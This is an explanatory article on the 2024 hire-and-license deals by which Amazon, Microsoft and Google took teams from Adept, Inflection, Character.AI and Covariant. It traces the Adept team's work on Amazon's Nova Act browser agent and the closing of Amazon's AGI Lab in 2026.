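# How AI teams hired from startups in 2024 fared at Amazon, Microsoft and Google

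## What a hire-and-license deal is and why companies used it

In a hire-and-license deal, a company hires a startup's founders and many of its staff and pays to license its technology, but does not buy the startup. Amazon, Microsoft and Google made such deals with four artificial intelligence startups in 2024. Lawyers and journalists also call this a reverse acqui-hire. In the older acqui-hire, a company buys a startup mainly to get its staff. The press often uses "acqui-hire" for both.

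The four deals looked similar at the start, but about two years later their results had little in common. In late July 2026, Amazon confirmed to GeekWire that it was closing its AGI Lab in San Francisco. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Amazon had built the research group around the team from Adept, a startup whose AI operated other software for users. A month earlier, Noam Shazeer, whom Google had hired from the chatbot startup Character.AI, said he was leaving Google for its rival OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026).

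The other two hired leaders had moved into more central roles at their buyers. Pieter Abbeel came to Amazon from the robotics startup Covariant, and in December 2025 Amazon put him in charge of the team that builds its base model, which is the model after its first and largest stage of training. Microsoft reorganized its AI divisions in March 2026, according to a message to employees (Nadella and Suleyman, 2026, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*). Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the chatbot startup Inflection, wrote in a memo published by Neowin that he would now concentrate on superintelligence and on building Microsoft's own models.

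A single deal can go well on one of three measures and badly on another: whether the hired people stayed, whether the buyer got what it wanted, and what became of the startup.

### How a deal works

In a hire-and-license deal, the buyer first offers jobs to the founders and engineers it wants, and they resign at about the same time. On 28 June 2024, for instance, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive David Luan, four of his co-founders and other staff, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024). The share of staff who leave varies widely. *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) reports that 30 of 130 people left Character.AI and all but two left Inflection.

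The buyer also signs contracts with the startup. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) describes two in the Microsoft–Inflection deal, alongside the employment agreements. One was a licence to the technology, and the other was a promise by the startup not to sue. The licence is normally non-exclusive, so the startup still owns the technology and may keep using it and licensing it to others. The promise protects the buyer from a startup that has just lost most of its engineers and might accuse it of poaching them or taking trade secrets. Both kinds of contract existed before 2024. In a guide to ordinary acqui-hires, the law firm Cooley describes a release of claims and a "defensive" licence for buyers who want only the team. Cooley puts the price of such teams at a few hundred thousand to two million dollars per person, far below the sums the AI deals reached.

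The licence fee goes to the startup, which passes most of it on to its shareholders. It can pay a dividend, which Kevin Kwok's *The HALO Effect* (2025) treats as typical and which leaves investors still owning part of the startup. It can also arrange to buy the investors out, as in the Character.AI deal reported in Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024). Adept's founders themselves arranged for Amazon's money to reach their backers, according to Albergotti's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (2024).

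The startup then carries on without its founders and much of its staff. It keeps the technology, some cash and whoever did not get or did not take an offer, and it needs a new chief executive, sometimes within hours. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft's chief executive announced in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024) that Suleyman and a second founder, Karén Simonyan, were joining the company. The same day, Inflection AI introduced Sean White as its new head in *The new Inflection* (2024) and turned from consumers to business customers. Character.AI promoted its general counsel to interim chief executive, as reported in The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Kwok notes that the structure is lawful only if the startup goes on operating on its own.

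Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, gives a legal reason why a buyer that wants only people would pay the startup a licence fee instead of putting all of the money into the hires' pay. Founders and directors who walked out and left the investors with nothing would risk claims that they had breached their duties to shareholders. The fee heads off those claims and lets the board present the transaction as a genuine commercial deal for technology. Microsoft gave a similar explanation. Fortune (2024) reported a spokesperson's statement that the payment to Inflection would make investors whole and prevent lawsuits over trade secrets. Albergotti adds a social reason, which is that engineers who may want to found another company one day cannot easily abandon the people who financed this one.

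### Who gets the money: an invented example

A hypothetical startup has 100 employees. Investors have put in $200 million and own half of the shares. The founders own 25 percent, the 40 engineers a buyer wants to hire together own 15 percent, and the other 60 employees own 10 percent. The investors have what Hutchinson calls the standard 1x liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before other shareholders are paid. The buyer is willing to spend $600 million in all.

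In a hire-and-license deal, the buyer might pay the startup a $300 million fee and offer $300 million in pay over four years, with $180 million for the founders and $120 million for the 40 engineers. The startup keeps $20 million to operate on and distributes the other $280 million. The investors' half would be only $140 million, so they use their preference to take $200 million instead. The other shareholders divide the remaining $80 million in proportion to their shares. If the buyer had purchased the whole company for $600 million, each group would have received its percentage of the price.

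| Recipient | Hire-and-license deal | Purchase of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $200 million | $300 million |
| Founders | $220 million ($40 million for shares, $180 million in pay) | $150 million |
| 40 hired engineers | $144 million ($24 million for shares, $120 million in pay) | $90 million |
| 60 other employees | $16 million | $60 million |
| Remaining company | $20 million | Nothing: the buyer owns it |

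The buyer spends the same amount either way, but the investors only break even, and the staff who stay behind receive almost three quarters less than they would have from a purchase. If anything, the example overstates what investors would receive, because their liquidation preference normally applies to a sale and a hire-and-license deal is not formally a sale. Hutchinson therefore expects investors to start adding terms to their contracts that cover such deals.

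It also assumes, in the 60 employees' favor, that they had already earned all of their shares. Startup shares usually vest, meaning that an employee earns them over several years and loses the unearned part by leaving early. If half of these employees' shares had not yet vested and the startup left those shares out of the distribution, their $16 million would fall to about $9 million. Some employment contracts make unvested shares vest at once if the company changes hands and the employee then loses the job. It is unclear whether a hire-and-license deal triggers such a clause, and Kwok wants contracts to say that it does.

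Kwok also maintained, in July 2025, that the deals up to then had let investors and remaining staff share in the proceeds much as an acquisition would. That is hard to reconcile with a deal from the same month, in which Google hired the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf. Recent employees got nothing until another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, according to *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* by the investment firm Founder Collective. Fridman also says that employees outside the deal often see their equity wiped out. The deal structure doesn't guarantee them a share, so their payout depends on what the founders and the board negotiate.

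### Compared with buying the company or recruiting its staff

Hire-and-license deals close quickly, with no merger agreement to negotiate. Haekens says they take weeks, and Kwok says they take roughly a tenth of the time of a traditional acquisition, with only days in some cases between the closing and the first day at the new employer. A large acquisition can take much longer and still fail. Hutchinson cites research showing that significant merger investigations last nearly a year on average. She gives the example of Penguin Random House, which agreed in 2020 to buy its rival Simon & Schuster for $2.2 billion, lost in court almost two years later and had to pay a $200 million break-up fee. AI models go out of date so fast that a startup that waited two years for a sale would have little left to sell.

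Recruiting the engineers one by one needs no approval either, and it is the cheapest option on paper because the buyer pays only the recruits. But the buyer cannot be sure that the rest of the team will follow the first few, and the startup has not promised not to sue. There is no standard price for that promise and the licence. Tessa Bernhardt, a lawyer speaking in Latham & Watkins' *Demystifying the Tech Acquihire Wave*, had seen payments to the remaining company ranging from a thousand dollars to millions, while the press was reporting billions.

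A hire-and-license deal costs the buyer less than a full purchase, mostly at the investors' expense. Hutchinson judges that a licence fee generally brings the people left behind far less than a sale of the company would, even when the headline price rivals that of an acquisition. According to Kwok, the payouts are also taxed as income rather than capital gains, so employees keep less of each dollar than the headline price suggests.

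A hire-and-license deal simplifies liabilities for the buyer. A company that buys all of a startup's shares takes on its debts, contracts and lawsuits along with its engineers. The venture capital firm CRV explains that with a licence and a release, the buyer can use the technology and hire the key people without taking over the whole company, and the old obligations stay with the startup.

Merger review is the most disputed difference. In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before a sufficiently large purchase of shares or assets. Microsoft and Inflection filed no notice, Fridman writes, and the other buyers have also acted as though the structure exempted them from review. The law professors Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) attribute the deals directly to tougher antitrust enforcement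 against startup acquisitions. In March 2026, the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appear designed solely to avoid the filing (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Microsoft denied that this was its purpose.

Kwok concedes that the deals would not exist without the antitrust climate, but he insists that they really are hiring and that the old acqui-hire was the legal fiction. The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Technology companies were already buying startups for their staff in the 2010s, so they wanted the teams long before they used the new structure. Fear of antitrust review explains why, in 2024, they hired the teams without buying the companies.

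### Why startups agreed

The startups were under pressure largely because of the cost of training models. Adept said in its announcement, quoted by GeekWire, that its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which it built its products. *Amazon Onboards Adept*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Adept had also tried to sell the whole company and talked to several potential buyers, including Meta. Haekens writes that Character.AI no longer develops its own models because it lacks the capital to train them.

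Inflection fits this explanation less well. It had raised more than $1.5 billion, its chatbot Pi had over a million users, and it publicly described its turn to business customers as an opportunity. But that was not much money by the standards of the field, and Adept had raised less, at $414 million. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic, another developer of leading models, has raised $8 billion from Amazon alone. Broughman and colleagues quote Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that anyone who wants to build a leading model must be a large company, partner with one or turn to governments.

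A startup that could not keep up had few good options. Selling outright to a technology giant risked a long review, and carrying on risked running out of money. Albergotti concluded that Adept's investors needed big returns but got only their money back, which was still better than losing everything.

### Why buyers wanted whole teams

A main attraction of hiring a whole team at once, according to Haekens, is that engineers who have already worked together can be productive sooner than strangers. AI companies have a further reason. Kwok argues that each year's models make the previous year's obsolete, while the knowledge gained in training them remains useful for the next ones, and that fairly few people have this knowledge. Albergotti applied the same reasoning to Adept. Of the three assets he thought it had (its people, its business software sales and its models), Amazon wanted only the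 people.

Haekens also sees the deals as a way to remove a competitive threat, or at least as having that effect, because the startup loses its leaders and best engineers. The licence does little to change that, since the startup may still own good technology but have nobody left who can improve it.

A buyer that pays for people rather than products loses what it paid for when they leave. Retention is the share of the hired people who are still at the buyer after a given time, and buyers usually try to raise it by making pay vest over time. In an ordinary acqui-hire, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a significant part of the purchase price goes into payments that typically depend on the team's staying. In the invented example, each of the 40 engineers is offered $3 million over four years. If it vests evenly, an engineer who leaves after two years keeps $1.5 million and gives up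 the rest. A rival that badly wants the engineer can cover the forfeited $1.5 million. The founders keep the $40 million they received for their old shares whether they stay or leave.

The four deals took place over six months in 2024. The date used for the Covariant deal is the month that labindex, an online directory of AI laboratories, lists for Abbeel's arrival at Amazon.

- March 2024: Microsoft and Inflection
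- June 2024: Amazon and Adept
- August 2024: Google and Character.AI
- August 2024: Amazon and Covariant

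## Amazon and Adept: what the hired team built, and who left

Adept was a San Francisco startup that trained AI models to operate ordinary office software. David Luan, who had held senior engineering posts at OpenAI and led Google's work on large language models, founded it in 2022 with other researchers. Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. Many business programs have no API, or one that covers only some of their functions, so office workers copy data between them by hand. Adept's models worked from the screen, as a person would.

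*Amazon Onboards Adept* gives the example of a recruiter who could tell the software to find promising candidates on LinkedIn and put their profiles into a Salesforce database. Fortune described longer jobs, in which the software would copy figures from documents into a spreadsheet, analyze them and produce a sales presentation. The field now calls this "computer use" and calls the systems that do it agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions.

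In March 2023 Adept raised $350 million at a reported valuation of $1 billion. It planned to release a complete agent in 2024, but its leaders were also looking for a buyer or a partner. *AI ‘Agent’ Startup Adept Has Talked to Potential Buyers, Including Meta* (Efrati and Mascarenhas) reports that the talks with Meta were unlikely to end in a purchase. On 18 June 2024 Fortune reported on talks with Microsoft, which already owned a stake in Adept. Ten days later the team went to Amazon.

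### The terms of June 2024

Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's AGI organization, explained the deal to his staff in a memo that Amazon gave to GeekWire. Luan brought four co-founders with him: Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot. Two other co-founders, Niki Parmar and Ashish Vaswani, had left Adept earlier to start Essential AI. Luan became head of a team called AGI Autonomy, and most of the other hires reported to him. A few product designers went to Amazon's devices division. Prasad also put Luan in charge of an existing Amazon group that used large models to automate work.

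The number of people who moved is less certain. GeekWire first reported "a few other employees", *Amazon Onboards Adept* put the share at two thirds of the staff, and Amazon said that about 20 people would stay behind. If those 20 were a third of the company, Adept had about 60 employees and Amazon hired about 40 of them, which fits GeekWire's later description of "several dozen" hires. LinkedIn listed around 100 Adept employees at the time, but its counts can include former employees who have not updated their profiles.

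The non-exclusive licence covered Adept's agent technology, its models and a few datasets. Prasad told his staff that the licence would speed up Amazon's plans for agents that automate software work. In public, Amazon played the technology down. Albergotti reports that Amazon did not consider the deal an acquisition because it had no interest in owning Adept's business or technology. Both statements can be true, since a company can use technology it does not own, but the second was more convenient for Amazon once the FTC had started asking questions about the deal.

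The companies did not disclose the price. Albergotti's unnamed sources said that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would roughly recover their $414 million. The total, about $440 million, is only a rough guide to what Amazon paid, because Adept may have had its own cash to return and the figures exclude the pay Amazon offered its new employees. Still, $440 million for about 40 people would be $11 million each, more than five times the top of Cooley's range for ordinary acqui-hires.

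### The company left behind

Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became its chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. Adept said it would focus on agents for business, using the models it already had, and work with partners who wanted agents in their own products. Albergotti thought this might be worth trying, perhaps with freely available models from other developers, though it deserved a lower valuation than the old plan.

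If each of 20 employees cost $500,000 a year, including overheads and computing, the reported $25 million would last Adept two and a half years without any revenue, or until about the end of 2026. It is unclear how the business has done. Sramana Mitra, a business writer, describes Adept as a private company that does not disclose its finances, and little other information about it is public.

### The AGI Lab

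Amazon founded the AGI Lab in December 2024, about five months after the hiring. Luan ran it and wrote Amazon's announcement with Pieter Abbeel, who had come from Covariant and was then working with Amazon's robotics division. The lab's first aim was to develop agents that could act "in the digital and physical worlds".

Luan and Abbeel wanted agents to learn from human feedback, notice and correct their own mistakes, and infer what a user is trying to achieve. One of their methods was to combine language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They also planned to study world models, which predict the results of an action, and to extend agents from software to physical machines. The lab would stay small so that each researcher had more computing power. They hoped to recruit a few dozen people, some from physics,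 mathematics and finance.

Luan told GeekWire that he was working on agents because they were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". Amazon had a more immediate reason, since investors and the press thought it was behind its rivals in AI. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) presented the hiring as an attempt to change that perception.

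The lab had about 80 people at its peak, according to figures from The Information that GeekWire repeated. That is about twice the number who seem to have come from Adept, so the Adept team did not produce the lab's work alone.

### How Nova Act works

The lab's main product was Nova Act. It consists of a model that operates a web browser and a toolkit that programmers use to build agents around the model. A programmer supplies the address of a web page and an instruction in plain English, for example to submit an employee's application for health benefits. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes what happens next in a technical summary, AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2025):

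1. The toolkit takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to the model along with the instruction.
2. The model generates a short piece of reasoning about the next step, followed by a command for the browser, such as a click on a button.
3. A safety filter checks the command.
4. The toolkit carries out the command with Playwright, a program for controlling browsers.
5. The toolkit takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete.

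A task can take up to 100 steps, and a browser session can last 30 minutes. If information is missing or the agent gets stuck, it can pass the case to a person.

Amazon designed the toolkit for dividing a job into small commands, though a programmer could put the whole job into one instruction. For a car rental, one command might search for the car, a second might choose it and a third might check out, with an instruction not to accept the extra insurance. Ordinary program code can check the result between commands and can itself do the most sensitive parts, such as entering a password.

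The reason for this design is that small errors add up. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The whole job then succeeds with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the code notices every failed step and the agent can retry it once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. The whole job then succeeds with a probability of 0.9975²⁰, or about 95 percent. Real errors are harder to handle because some go unnoticed and some cannot be undone.

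Luan made reliability the lab's priority. He told VentureBeat that nobody would use an agent again if it updated a customer record correctly nine times and deleted the database the tenth time. Alex Heath, introducing his interview with Luan in The Verge's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, also said that agents "aren't really that reliable at all".

Amazon's researchers first trained the model on examples that human annotators had prepared. They then used reinforcement learning in imitations of common business tools, such as customer databases, travel sites and project planners. Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* calls these "RL gyms". In them, the model can make thousands of mistakes without booking a real flight or damaging real records. The researchers trained the model together with the software that controls the browser, and Amazon attributes much of the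 product's reliability to this joint training.

The version Amazon now sells runs on a customized form of Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite model. Adept seems to have contributed mainly its methods. In his farewell post, Luan wrote that the lab had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept", according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. If that is right, the people who knew the recipes were worth more to Amazon than the models it had licensed.

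Like other browser agents, Nova Act is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which a malicious web page contains text that the model treats as an instruction. AWS trained the model to resist such attacks but does not guarantee that it always will, and advises customers to limit the agent to a list of approved sites.

### From research preview to paid service

Amazon released Nova Act as a research preview on 31 March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon introduces Nova Act* (2025). That was nine months after it hired the Adept team. Amazon also used the model in its voice assistant Alexa+ to carry out tasks on websites that lacked a suitable API.

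Amazon published test results with the preview. On ScreenSpot, which measures whether a model can find and use the right item on a screen, Nova Act scored 93.9 percent for text items, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 90.0 percent and OpenAI's computer-use model at 88.3 percent. Nova Act also led on icons. On GroundUI Web, a similar test, it came last of the three with 80.5 percent, while the other two scored 82.5 and 82.3 percent. Amazon tested its rivals' models itself. Both tests measure single actions, so a good score does not show that an agent can finish a long task.

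A preview for AWS customers followed on 16 July 2025. According to AWS (2025), it added the access controls and data storage that companies expect. AWS's *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025) announced Nova Act's general availability on 2 December 2025, about 17 months after the hiring. AWS now sold it as a finished service.

AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* advertised "over 90% task reliability". Even if accurate, that figure allows almost one run in ten to fail, close to the rate in Luan's example of an agent nobody would use. The comparison is a little unfair, since a failed run may only mean that the agent stopped halfway, which is much less serious than a deleted database. But a company that relied on Nova Act for important work would still need someone to check it.

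Amazon has named five customers, including one of its own businesses:

- **Hertz** uses Nova Act to test whether customers can make, change and cancel car reservations on its website. A Hertz director said that testing which used to take weeks now takes hours.
- **1Password**, which makes a password manager, uses it to sign in to web applications. One prompt works on hundreds of different sites.
- **Sola Systems**, a startup that automates office work for other companies, runs processes with it hundreds of thousands of times a month.
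- **Amazon Leo**, Amazon's satellite internet business, tests its website and apps with it. The agent works through a test once, and the software then replays the recorded steps without using the model, which is three times faster.
- **The PGA TOUR**, which organizes professional golf tournaments, uses it for website tests across several regions and time zones, according to the product page, AWS's *Amazon Nova Act*.

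Three of the five use Nova Act to test their own websites or apps. Testing suits an agent that sometimes fails, because a mistake leads to a false alarm or a missed bug rather than a misdirected customer payment. It is also much narrower than the goal Luan and Abbeel had announced, which was to build agents for the "digital and physical worlds". The customers' statements come from Amazon's marketing and include no sales figures, so they show that Nova Act has real uses but not that it earned back what Amazon spent on the team.

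### Was Nova Act the best browser agent?

When Luan left, he said Nova Act had reached the top of the leaderboard for REAL Bench, a test of browser agents. AGI, Inc., a startup separate from Amazon's lab, created the test. Garg's *Introducing REAL Bench* describes its 112 tasks, which take place on close copies of 11 popular websites. In some tasks the agent has to find information, and a language model grades the answer. In others the agent has to do something on the site, and a program compares the site's final state with the correct one. An agent gets no credit for completing part of a task.

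The test was difficult when it came out. The best general model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering, completed 41.1 percent of the tasks. AGI, Inc.'s own agent completed 45 percent, and OpenAI's computer-use agent completed 7.1 percent.

Amazon reported in December 2025 that Nova Act beat other models on the first and second versions of REAL Bench. But *REAL*, a separate collection of results from Stanford AIMS Lab, ranks Nova Act 1.0 eighth, with 63.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, with 74.7 percent.

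The Stanford data do not refute Amazon's claim, however, because not every system attempted all 233 test items, so one system's average may rest on easier tasks than another's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning appears twice, with scores of 72 percent and 41 percent. Together, the two sources show at most that Nova Act was among the stronger browser agents in late 2025. Whether it was the best depends on the version of the test and who ran it.

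### Who left, and when

By the time Nova Act went on general sale, three of the five co-founders who had come to Amazon had left. Luan left within the next three months. GeekWire traced all five through their LinkedIn profiles in February 2026.

| Co-founder | Time at Amazon | Situation in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erich Elsen | Four months | Principal research scientist at Databricks, a data software company |
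| Augustus Odena | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| Maxwell Nye | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| David Luan | About 20 months | Leaving for a new project |
| Kelsey Szot | Still there | On Amazon's AGI team |

Elsen left before the AGI Lab existed. Odena and Nye stayed until around the middle of 2025, after the research preview but before the finished service.

Luan was still defending the deal six months before he resigned. Ha (2025) reported in *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire* that he called such arrangements "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon. He also hoped people would remember him as "an AI research innovator rather than a deal structure innovator".

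Luan wrote in his farewell post that he could have taken on more at Amazon, but "with AGI so close" he had decided to spend all of his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. This is a plausible reason for a researcher who had become a vice president, although few executives criticize their employer in a farewell post. Shortly before he left, in late 2025, Amazon had put Peter DeSantis, who oversaw its custom chips, in charge of the wider organization that included the AGI team. Luan praised DeSantis and did not link the reorganization to his departure. Amazon declined to comment beyond the post.

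Luan wrote that he had "a bet for what's next" but did not say what it was. He does not appear to have announced a new company since then.

Szot and Bryan Silverthorn, both senior people from Adept, were still at Amazon in February 2026. Silverthorn, a director of applied science, was leading research on training agent models. It is unclear whether either is still there. GeekWire's report on the closure of the lab's site in July does not mention them.

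The rest of the Adept team seems to have stayed longer than its founders. GeekWire reports that more than a dozen of the Adept hires, including Luan, had left by July 2026. If Amazon hired 40 people and 15 of them left, about 62 percent were still there after two years, just before the layoffs, compared with at most 20 percent of the founders. Keeping 62 percent of the team might satisfy a buyer that mainly wanted capable engineers, but Amazon had also hired Luan to lead the work, and he left while his main product was still new.

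Luan wrote that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". The known moves support only part of this claim. Adept's people did lead this work at Amazon. Two of the founders went to Meta, but it is unclear from their job titles whether they work on computer use. Elsen's new employer, Databricks, is better known for data software than for browser agents. None of the five went to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make some of the best-known competing agents. Less prominent Adept employees may well have joined those companies, and other labs may have borrowed Adept's ideas, but Luan gave no names or examples.

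## Why Amazon closed the AGI Lab in July 2026

Amazon closed the AGI Lab in July 2026, five months after its former head, David Luan, left the company in February. The lab was already under new management when he left. In its public statements, Amazon talked about "focus" across the whole AGI organization but gave no reason for closing this lab in particular. Judging by the dates, the decisive change probably came in December 2025, when Amazon appointed a new AI chief and put one researcher in charge of its frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The departures of Adept's founders made the lab easier to close but were probably not the main cause.

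### A new chief in December 2025

Amazon created the AGI organization in 2023 as it rushed to produce a language model that could compete with ChatGPT. Rohit Prasad, previously the head scientist of the voice assistant Alexa, led the organization, and former Alexa executives held nearly all of its other leading posts, according to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025). The AGI Lab was a small part of this organization, which developed Nova, Amazon's family of models for text, images and video.

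On 17 December 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in a memo that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. Peter DeSantis, a 27-year Amazon veteran who had run much of its cloud infrastructure, would lead a new group combining the AI models with Amazon's custom chips and quantum computing research. Jassy also put Pieter Abbeel in charge of the frontier model research team. Jassy presented the departure as Prasad's decision, GeekWire reports, although Prasad had launched the Nova 2 models only two weeks earlier and had given no hint in an interview that he was about to leave.

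Jassy justified the new group by citing "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. If one executive runs the model and chip teams, engineers can adapt a model to the chip and plan the next chip around the model, which makes each answer cheaper to produce. The saving is largest for a model that many customers use heavily. That would give DeSantis a reason to prefer a few such models to many specialized ones, though Jassy did not draw this conclusion. CRN's *Amazon CEO Says New AI Leader Has ‘Unified Focus’* also quotes him on "the team we've called 'AGI'", which sounds as if he did not expect to keep the name.

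### The cuts of July 2026

Amazon cut jobs in the AGI organization on Wednesday, 22 July 2026, and did not publish the number. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*, learned from online forums that some of the affected employees worked under AGI data services vice president Adeeb Shanaa and AGI information vice president Vishal Sharma. Others worked on customizing models or on post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into a usable product, according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026). These details come from employees' online posts, which show where some of the cuts fell but not how large they were or which teams had no cuts.

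Later that week, The Information reported that Amazon was also closing the AGI Lab, which was about 19 months old. A spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that the San Francisco site would close.

On 28 July, Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun winding down most of its flagship Nova models. The list included the high-end model Premier, Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. Amazon did not dispute the list when Reuters asked. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, a spokesperson replied that the company continued to support the Nova models its customers relied on and was investing in "the next generation of frontier model research".

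| Part of Amazon's AI work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AGI Lab and its San Francisco site | Closed |
| Affected employees | Could look for other jobs at Amazon |
| Nova Act, the lab's browser agent | Stayed on sale |
| Nova Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas | Went into maintenance |
| Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic and Nova Forge | Stayed in the product line |
| Frontier model research under Abbeel | Continued, with more resources |

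Existing customers can still use the four Nova models that Amazon has moved to maintenance status, but the company no longer puts much work into improving them. Some employees call this status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. Nova Act and the model it runs on, Nova 2 Lite, were not among the four, so Nova Act's customers had no immediate reason to switch. It is less clear who is responsible for improving Nova Act now that the lab is gone.

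It is also unclear what happened to the lab's staff. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* described the people who built the lab as "being let go", while Amazon stressed that they could explore other roles. Both can be true, since an employee who loses one job may find another at the same company. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon lays off staff in artificial general intelligence unit*, counted more than 100 advertised jobs in the AGI organization at the time of the first cuts, but Amazon has not said how many people from the lab took one.

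### Was Amazon focusing or retreating?

Amazon said it closed the lab because it was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers". Its spokesperson added, in the statement published in CRN's *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, that large AI models remained "one of the most important things we're working on".

Amazon's actions over the following months largely support this. It stopped developing four models and moved resources to one. On 1 December 2026, Abbeel's group released Ergo, a new model that Amazon (2026) describes as built for software development and agents. But a company can describe almost any cut as focus, and the statement does not explain why a lab that worked on agents was outside that focus when Amazon itself said agents were so important to its customers.

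Amazon was spending more on agents when it closed the lab. According to GeekWire's report on the closure, AWS has a $1 billion program that places engineers with companies building agents. AWS had a group for "agentic AI" by December 2025 and sold several agent products. So by the summer of 2026, other groups at Amazon could have taken over both kinds of work the lab did. AWS could sell and support agents, and Abbeel's group could train the models behind them. This overlap would explain how Amazon could close an agent lab while investing heavily in agents, but Amazon has not said that it closed the lab to remove an overlap.

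The Next Web gave a much less flattering explanation in July, writing that Amazon had "quit a race it never led" and would now make its money by selling infrastructure and other companies' models. Wilkins (2026) was harsher still in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*.

There is good evidence that Amazon was behind. In December 2025, the previous version of its flagship Nova model ranked 79th on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, according to *Amazon’s bet that AI benchmarks don’t matter*. Two months earlier, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein had put AWS in "last place" among cloud companies in AI, Goldman reports. DeSantis himself conceded to CNBC in June 2026 that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" on the biggest and hardest tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*.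 Nova models were also expensive to run for what they delivered.

Although Amazon was behind, it still seems to have been trying to compete. In the same interview, DeSantis said he hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". The Next Web's July article on the lab concluded that Amazon had stopped trying to build the most capable model itself, but within about a week the publication described a bet on "one genuinely competitive foundation model". Wilkins also wrote that Amazon was moving its resources into a new project, which does not look like a retreat from AI models.

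The release of Ergo shows that Amazon did not stop building large models, but it does not show that Amazon caught up with its rivals. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) also quotes Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy, who thought Amazon had needed "a step backwards to take more steps forwards". Anderson's description fits the sequence of events better than "retreat" does, although he had the advantage of speaking in December, after Ergo's release.

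The quality of the lab's work is another reason to doubt that Amazon closed it because the company had fallen behind its competitors. The lab specialized in browser agents, and Nova Act was among the stronger ones in late 2025. The low LMArena ranking belonged to a general Nova model. If Amazon had simply wanted to abandon its weakest areas, it would have kept the lab and given up the frontier model.

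### A narrower plan and scarce computing power

The change of chief explains the choice better. Prasad and DeSantis seem to have judged Amazon's models by different standards. Prasad dismissed public benchmarks as "noisy" and promoted Nova Forge, a service that lets companies adapt Nova models with their own data. He told GeekWire that he wanted "generally intelligent systems that you can specialize for your purpose". By that standard, it made sense to build a range of models for different uses and to keep a separate lab for agents. DeSantis compared Amazon's models with the best in the world and concluded that they fell short. A company that wants to close that gap within a year has to put its best researchers and most of its research computing on the same model.

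The cuts in July followed the same logic. The Next Web writes that Amazon had spread its efforts over text, image and video models under Prasad, while DeSantis concentrated people and "scarce compute" on fewer projects. Omni is the clearest case. In *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 pointed out that Amazon had made Omni a highlight of its annual re:Invent conference in December 2025 and that the model was in maintenance within eight months. Amazon can hardly have learned everything about Omni's prospects in that time. The departure of the executive who launched it, at the end of 2025, may have hurt the model most.

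Amazon closed the lab seven months after DeSantis's appointment, a reasonable time for a new chief to review what he had inherited, and four months before the next re:Invent, where it planned to present its new model. Before Luan left, DeSantis already had the authority to close the lab and a plan that gave it no obvious place. None of this proves that he decided in December to close it. He may have kept an open mind until Luan resigned or until work on the new model needed more resources.

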